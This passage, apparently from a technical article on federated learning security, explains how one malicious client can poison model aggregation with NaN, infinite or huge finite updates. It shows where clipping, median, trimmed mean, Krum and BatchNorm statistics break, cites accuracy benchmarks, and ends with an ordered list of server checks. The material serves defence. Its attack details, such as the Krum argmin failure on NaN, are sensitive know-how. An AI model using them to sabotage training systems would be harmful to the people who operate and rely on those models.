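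The protocol works with whole numbers, so clients must convert their floating-point updates. A client might limit every value to between −1 and 1, multiply by 32,767 and round, so that 0.1 becomes 3,277. An infinite value becomes the limit, 32,767. Whole numbers have no code for NaN, so the result of converting one depends on the hardware and software. Common ARM instructions give zero, while common Intel ones give the most negative integer. Zero is harmless, but the most negative integer could act like a huge update unless the software limits the value again. Either way, the sum the server decodes is finite, so a check for non-finite values after decoding will not detect the fault.

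The conversion takes place on the client, so a malicious client can ignore the limit. With 1,000 clients, the sum must be able to hold 32,767 from every client. One client can send 32,767,000 by itself, which moves the average by 1, while an honest client can move it by at most 0.001. The attacker can therefore choose almost any average between −1 and 1 for every parameter.

That range is enough to ruin a model whose weights are typically around 0.05. Encoding the updates as whole numbers prevents an attacker from sending NaN directly, but the model can still overflow and produce NaN when a client runs it. If every weight becomes 1 in a network with 512 units per layer and no normalisation, each layer multiplies its input by 512, so values that start at 1 exceed the float32 limit at the fifteenth layer.

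### Proofs of a bounded norm

A server can limit the length of hidden updates by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its update without disclosing it. It then proves that the squares of the committed values add up to no more than $\tau^2$, so the update's length is at most $\tau$. It must also prove that the masked message contains the same update, or it could commit to a small update and send a large one. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails.

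The proof has to limit each entry as well as the sum of the squared entries. The arithmetic behind such proofs wraps around at a large number, so the squares of very large entries could add up to a small total and appear to satisfy the limit.

The client's weight needs a limit too. In Google's 2019 design, the client multiplies its update by its example count $n_k$ before sending it, and the server divides the sum of these products by the sum of the counts. A client with more examples may legitimately send a longer vector, so the proof has to show that the product is no longer than $n_k\tau$. It also has to show that $n_k$ is below a cap, so that a client can't dominate the average by reporting a false count.

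Like clipping, these proofs limit a malicious client but still let it keep pushing the model in a harmful direction. The client also cannot send NaN, because the committed values are whole numbers, or use the allowance meant for other clients. Proofs take time and bandwidth, and for a ResNet-18 they must cover about 11 million parameters. That overhead is easier to justify for phones, where the server knows little about who is taking part, than for ten hospitals that might agree to let the server inspect their updates.

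## Tests of defences against one client

A server can limit a malicious client in several ways if it can read each upload, which secure aggregation prevents. Each defence also tests the explanations above. For example, if a server rejects every NaN upload and the loss still becomes NaN, finite values must be the cause. Most published tests use attacks in which several malicious clients send finite values, so how a defence handles a single NaN has to be inferred from its arithmetic and the functions used to implement it.

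### Rejecting non-finite uploads

The defence that needs the least computation is to check every number in an upload and reject the whole upload if any is NaN or Inf. This blocks NaN values that a client sends directly. The server must run the check before multiplying by any weights, because multiplying NaN by zero still gives NaN. It must also run the check after any change of number format, because a conversion can create an Inf. The check must cover BatchNorm's buffers and the example count as well as the trained parameters. The server then divides by the total weight of the clients it accepted.

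For a ResNet-18, this requires one pass over about 11 million numbers per client, which is negligible compared with training. The main drawback is that the model also loses updates from honest clients whose training overflowed. If these clients have unusual data, the model learns less from it.

The server's arithmetic can overflow even when every upload is finite. NVIDIA FLARE's averaging code multiplies each upload by its client's weight and divides by the total weight only at the end. If a client with a weight of 600 sends $10^{36}$, the product is $6 \times 10^{38}$, which is too large for float32, and the average becomes Inf. Dividing the weights by their total beforehand avoids this overflow, but testing the finished average, as TensorFlow Federated does, catches other cases too.

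The server also needs a minimum number of accepted uploads, because a badly damaged global model can make every honest client overflow and leave only the attacker's upload to accept. If fewer than half the uploads pass, discarding the round and returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer.

Neither test stops finite weights of $10^{20}$, which overflow only when a client runs the model, or a negative running variance.

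### Norm clipping

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $\tau$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right).$$

With $K$ equally weighted clients, one client can then move the average by at most $\tau/K$ per round. It can no longer replace the global model with one of its choice in a single round, or send weights that overflow immediately.

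Clipping fails if the update contains an Inf. Take the update (0.1, Inf, 0.2) and $\tau = 1$.

1. The length of the update is Inf.
2. The scaling factor is 1/Inf, which is 0.
3. Multiplying the update by 0 gives (0, NaN, 0), because 0 × Inf is NaN.
4. The average, and so the global model, has a NaN in the second position.

If the update contains a NaN, the outcome depends on how clipping is implemented. The update's length is NaN, and so is $\tau$ divided by the length. Python's built-in `min(1, x)` returns 1 when `x` is NaN, so the update passes through unclipped. NumPy's and PyTorch's `minimum` functions return NaN, which turns every entry of the update into NaN. PyTorch's function for clipping gradients can raise an error when the length is not finite, but this option is off by default. Very large finite entries are less of a problem. If the entries are $10^{20}$, their squares overflow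 and the length is again Inf, but clipping then multiplies each entry by 0 and gets 0, so the server loses only the attacker's update.

Limiting the length of an update only loosely limits how much any single parameter can change. An update of length 1 spread evenly over 11 million parameters changes each of them by 0.0003. One attacker among ten can concentrate the whole update in a single output bias and shift it by 0.1 per round, or by 10 over 100 rounds if honest training does not push it back. Jin and colleagues exploited the same weakness in their attack on a ResNet-18.

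The limit has to suit the model. Li and colleagues set it to the median length of all updates received so far, which attackers cannot control if they are a minority. If honest updates get shorter as training converges, this median lags behind, so late in training the attacker can send longer updates relative to the honest ones. Using past lengths also makes the server vulnerable to a single NaN. If the code stores a NaN length and its median function returns NaN, the limit is NaN in every later round, even if the attacker has left.

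Centred clipping has a similar weakness. It limits each update's distance from the previous round's aggregate, so a NaN in one aggregate spreads to all later ones. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that centred clipping is biased even with finite values. Even if it starts from the exact mean of the honest updates, each attacker outside the clipping radius adds a vector whose length is the radius divided by the number of clients. With the radius used in the paper's analysis, attackers who all pull in the same direction shift the first step by $\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}$ times the spread of the honest updates, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. With 20 clients, the shift is 0.22 times the spread for one attacker and 0.43 times for five.

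### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the values that the clients sent. In the ten-client example, let the nine honest updates for a parameter be 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, while the attacker sends −50.9. The plain average is −5. In order, the ten values are

−50.9, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, **0.09**, **0.10**, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14,

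and the median is halfway between the two in bold, 0.095. If the attacker sends a huge positive number instead, the median is 0.105. Nothing finite that it sends can move the result outside that range. (PyTorch returns the lower of the two middle values, so its results would be 0.09 and 0.10.)

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and an attacker sends the opposite of their mean, (−4, −5, −6). The honest mean is (4, 5, 6). The plain average of all four vectors is (2, 2.5, 3), and the trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end, is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), so trimming helps only a little against such a mild attack. If the attacker multiplied its vector by a million, the trimmed mean would stay the same,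 while every value in the plain average would fall to about −1 million or lower.

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. With $K$ clients of which $M$ may be malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $K - M - 2$ nearest neighbours and returns the update with the smallest total. An extreme update is far from all the others, so its total is large. A variant called Multi-Krum discards less of the clients' work by averaging several of the updates with the smallest totals.

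### What one NaN does to these rules

The proofs for these rules assume that every input is a real number. NaN can't be ordered and its distance from any number is undefined, so the result depends on the implementation. NumPy and PyTorch sort NaN to the end of a list, as if it were the largest value. Their `median` functions return NaN if any input is NaN, while `nanmedian` ignores NaN inputs. Their `argmin` functions, which find the position of the smallest value, return the position of a NaN if there is one. Python's built-in sort uses less-than comparisons, which are always false for NaN, so it can leave the other numbers out of order.

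For the ten-client example, with NaN in place of −50.9, these behaviours imply the following results.

| Rule and implementation | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, with `median` | NaN |
| Median, with `nanmedian` | 0.10 |
| Median, by sorting and averaging the middle two | 0.105 |
| Trimmed mean, by sorting and dropping one value at each end | 0.105 |
| Trimmed mean, by subtracting the extremes from the total | NaN |
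| Krum, with `argmin` | NaN, because it selects the attacker's update |
| Multi-Krum, by sorting the scores | Finite, because the attacker's score comes last |

Krum's failure is the most surprising, because the rule is designed to exclude extreme updates. The NaN update's distances to all the others are NaN, so its score is NaN, and `argmin` selects it. One malicious client could then replace the entire aggregate update with NaN, whereas Krum would have rejected an extreme finite update.

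Subtracting the extremes from the total is also unsafe when all the values are finite. If the attacker sends $10^{20}$, adding the honest values to it in float32 rounds them away, and subtracting $10^{20}$ then leaves zero.

Some newer rules correctly identify the malicious client, but its NaN values can still reach the aggregate. The truncated-quadratic rule of Wang, Sheng and colleagues, which they prove withstands any malicious share below one half, gives zero weight to any update further than a threshold from the current estimate. The algorithm still includes these updates in a weighted sum, so code that follows it literally computes 0 × NaN, which is NaN. FedLAW, which Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) propose in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, has the same problem. The server learns a weight for each client and sets those of suspicious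 clients to zero, but it then multiplies the matrix of all the gradients by the list of weights, so a single NaN column makes the product NaN. Their proof also assumes that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. They enforce this by clipping, which does not remove an Inf.

Bucketing averages client updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, so one NaN upload makes its whole group's average NaN. With groups of two, the server loses an honest client's update along with the attacker's, even if the robust rule handles NaN well. Rejecting non-finite uploads before aggregation prevents every failure in this subsection except the loss of honest values to rounding.

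### Accuracy against finite attacks

Li and colleagues tested these rules on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and five malicious clients out of 20. The table shows percentage accuracy with no attack and under the large inner product attack, in which each attacker sends −100 times the honest mean. Under this attack, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 10% on both kinds of data.

| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, attack | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, attack |
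|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.04 | 72.32 | 27.09 | 21.47 |
| Median | 80.74 | 65.01 | 57.62 | 16.96 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.76 | 61.13 | 62.98 | 18.61 |
| Centred clipping | 80.01 | 10.00 | 63.39 | 10.00 |
| Clustering | 80.15 | 10.00 | 61.45 | 10.00 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.71 | 78.44 | 62.52 | 31.24 |

ClippedClustering, Li and colleagues' own method, clips the updates, sorts them into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. The attackers' updates point the opposite way from the honest ones, so they should form a separate group. Clustering without clipping scored 10%, probably because the attackers' updates were so large that the model was ruined if they entered the larger group in even one round.

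The median lost nearly 16 points on IID data because it limits the attackers' influence without cancelling it. If the honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution, five attackers at one extreme move the median of 20 values by about 0.43 standard deviations. The parameter then moves the wrong way whenever its honest mean is smaller than that shift. Honest updates differ more on non-IID data, so the shift is larger and reverses the update for more parameters. This fits the much lower scores in the last column.

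A single attacker among 20 moves the median by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the trimmed mean by about 0.10 if it drops one value at each end. When Li and colleagues varied the number of attackers on IID data, the median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering held up well against most attacks, especially when there were few attackers.

Krum did worse against a single subtle attacker, losing about ten points of accuracy when one client sent −0.5 times the honest mean. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Let $\mu$ be the mean honest update and $\sigma$ the typical length of each client's random deviation from it. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2\sigma^2$, and between the attacker's update and an honest one it is about $\sigma^2 + 2.25\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The attacker therefore scores better than the honest clients when $\sigma > 1.5\lVert\mu\rVert$,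 and Krum then selects its update, which points in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. With non-IID data, Krum reached 27.09% accuracy, compared with about 63% for plain averaging. Under FedSGD on non-IID CIFAR-10, the median reached 10.00% and the plain mean 81.15%. Suppose only one client in ten has images of some class, and it sends an update of 1 for a parameter while the others send 0. The median is 0, so the rule discards that client's update just as it would if the client were malicious.

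The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues reports more favourable results for the defences. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks in which four of 20 clients are malicious. Only the aggregation rule differs from the server's calculation in FedAvg.

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 64.1 | 64.3 |
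| Centred clipping | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Median | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Krum | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| FLTrust | 72.7 | 70.8 |
| DnC | 76.5 | 75.4 |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the updates that lie furthest along it. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset, which not every server has. On IID data, norm clipping and the trimmed mean did barely better than plain averaging.

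The median's 71.0% on non-IID data in Zhang and colleagues' tests is far above the 16.96% that Li and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues used a milder non-IID split and slightly fewer attackers, and they averaged over attacks, some of which hardly harm the median. In their tests on non-IID MNIST, Krum scored 45.8% and the trimmed mean 48.8%, both below the 56.5% for plain averaging, while FLTrust reached 90.8%.

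Worst-case scores are more useful to an operator who does not know which attack to expect. Wang, Sheng and colleagues ran six attacks on MNIST with 20 clients, five of them malicious, and half the data sorted by label. The lowest score across the attacks was 95.03% for the truncated-quadratic rule, 88.08% for the median, 87.92% for the trimmed mean and 12.62% for a revised version of Krum. With six malicious clients and 70% of the data sorted by label, the median fell to 9.21% and the trimmed mean to 10.29%, while the truncated-quadratic rule scored 92.07%.

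The same tests contain a possible sign of NaN. Huber aggregation, which Wang, Sheng and colleagues prove equivalent to centred clipping, scored 9.82% under one attack in all five settings they tabulate, with no variation between runs. That is exactly the share of fours in the MNIST test set. A model that collapsed but stayed finite would probably predict different digits in different runs. NaN outputs would explain the repetition if the evaluation code always chose the same class when the scores were NaN, but accuracy alone can't confirm this.

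Parsa and colleagues tested defences with 200 clients and strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with 40% of the clients sending inverted gradients. Centred clipping and a rule based on the geometric median diverged, while FedLAW reached 59.38% accuracy and the next-best method 56.24%. The network used group normalisation, so BatchNorm's running statistics cannot have caused the divergence. However, because the test had so many attackers, it provides little evidence of how these rules would perform against one.

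The worst-case score in González and colleagues' library takes the highest accuracy that each run reached at any point, then the lowest of these across attacks, so it can miss a collapse into NaN late in a run. Shejwalkar and colleagues' scoring can miss this too. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST, an easy dataset to defend, and 40% used only simple attacks. Attacks designed for a particular defence lower figures like the ones above.

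The rules also take longer to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, most of those based on robust statistics took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain mean, which is usually acceptable because a mean is so quick to compute. DeepSight, a backdoor defence that examines each model's structure and outputs, took about 1.7 million times as long as the plain mean.

### Protecting BatchNorm's statistics

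The defences above can also be applied to running means and variances, but these statistics can fail in their own ways. A server can keep them out of the average, as SiloBN and FedBN do, but it then has no complete model to test or give to a new participant until someone computes fresh statistics. Group and layer normalisation avoid the problem by storing no statistics, although models that use them may train less well on some tasks. Guerraoui and colleagues also mention a method that removes BatchNorm and standardises the convolutional layers' weights instead.

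If the server does average variances, it can force them to be non-negative, which works better before averaging than after. In the earlier example, nine clients send a variance of 1 and the attacker sends −19. Replacing −19 with zero before averaging gives 0.9, which is almost harmless. Replacing the average of −1 with zero also prevents the NaN in that layer, but the layer then divides by $\sqrt{0.00001}$ and its output is about 316 times too large. In a plain stack with 16 such layers, scores that are normally about 10 would exceed the float32 limit, and the loss could still become NaN. Excluding any client that sends a negative variance is safer than either correction, since no honest client has one.

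A median handles both negative and very large variances. In the same example, the median is 1 whatever finite number the attacker sends. When Guerraoui and colleagues used a median against their three sign-flipping clients, Federated BatchNorm recovered almost exactly its no-attack accuracy of about 80%. It did so on both of their non-IID splits, and also under ALIE and inner product manipulation.

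With ordinary BatchNorm, the median restored accuracy only to the poor level that the layer already had on non-IID data. Under the two stronger attacks, accuracy was lower still. A robust rule can remove false statistics, but it cannot correct the mismatch between clients that causes this poor performance.

In federated BatchNorm, the extra variance term for the distances between the clients' means also needs a robust rule. If it remains a plain average, one client can inflate the variance by sending a false mean of a million.

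### Server checks in order

A server that sees individual uploads can combine these defences. The order matters because several later steps fail on values that earlier ones remove.

1. **Check names, shapes and number types, then convert the upload to the format used for averaging.** An array full of NaN still passes.
2. **Reject any upload with a non-finite parameter, buffer or example count.** Huge finite weights, negative variances and false counts still pass.
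3. **Cap the example counts and compute the weights from the accepted clients only.** A client with an ordinary weight can still send an update of any length.
4. **Reject negative running variances and take the median of the remaining statistics, or leave the statistics out.** The trained weights remain open to attack.
5. **Clip the trained parameters by length, measured without the running statistics.** The attacker can still push by $\tau/K$ every round and can concentrate the push on a few parameters.
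6. **Combine the clipped updates with a median, a trimmed mean or another robust rule.** A small bias remains in each round, and with non-IID data the rule may discard what honest clients with unusual data have learned.
7. **Check that the new global model is finite.** Its weights may still overflow when a client runs it.
8. **Run the new model on a trusted batch, in both training and evaluation mode, and keep the old model if the loss is non-finite or jumps.** Random inputs are enough to reveal most overflows, but only real data can reveal a loss of accuracy. A slow decline or a backdoor can still get through, and an attacker that makes the model fail this test in every round can stop training altogether.
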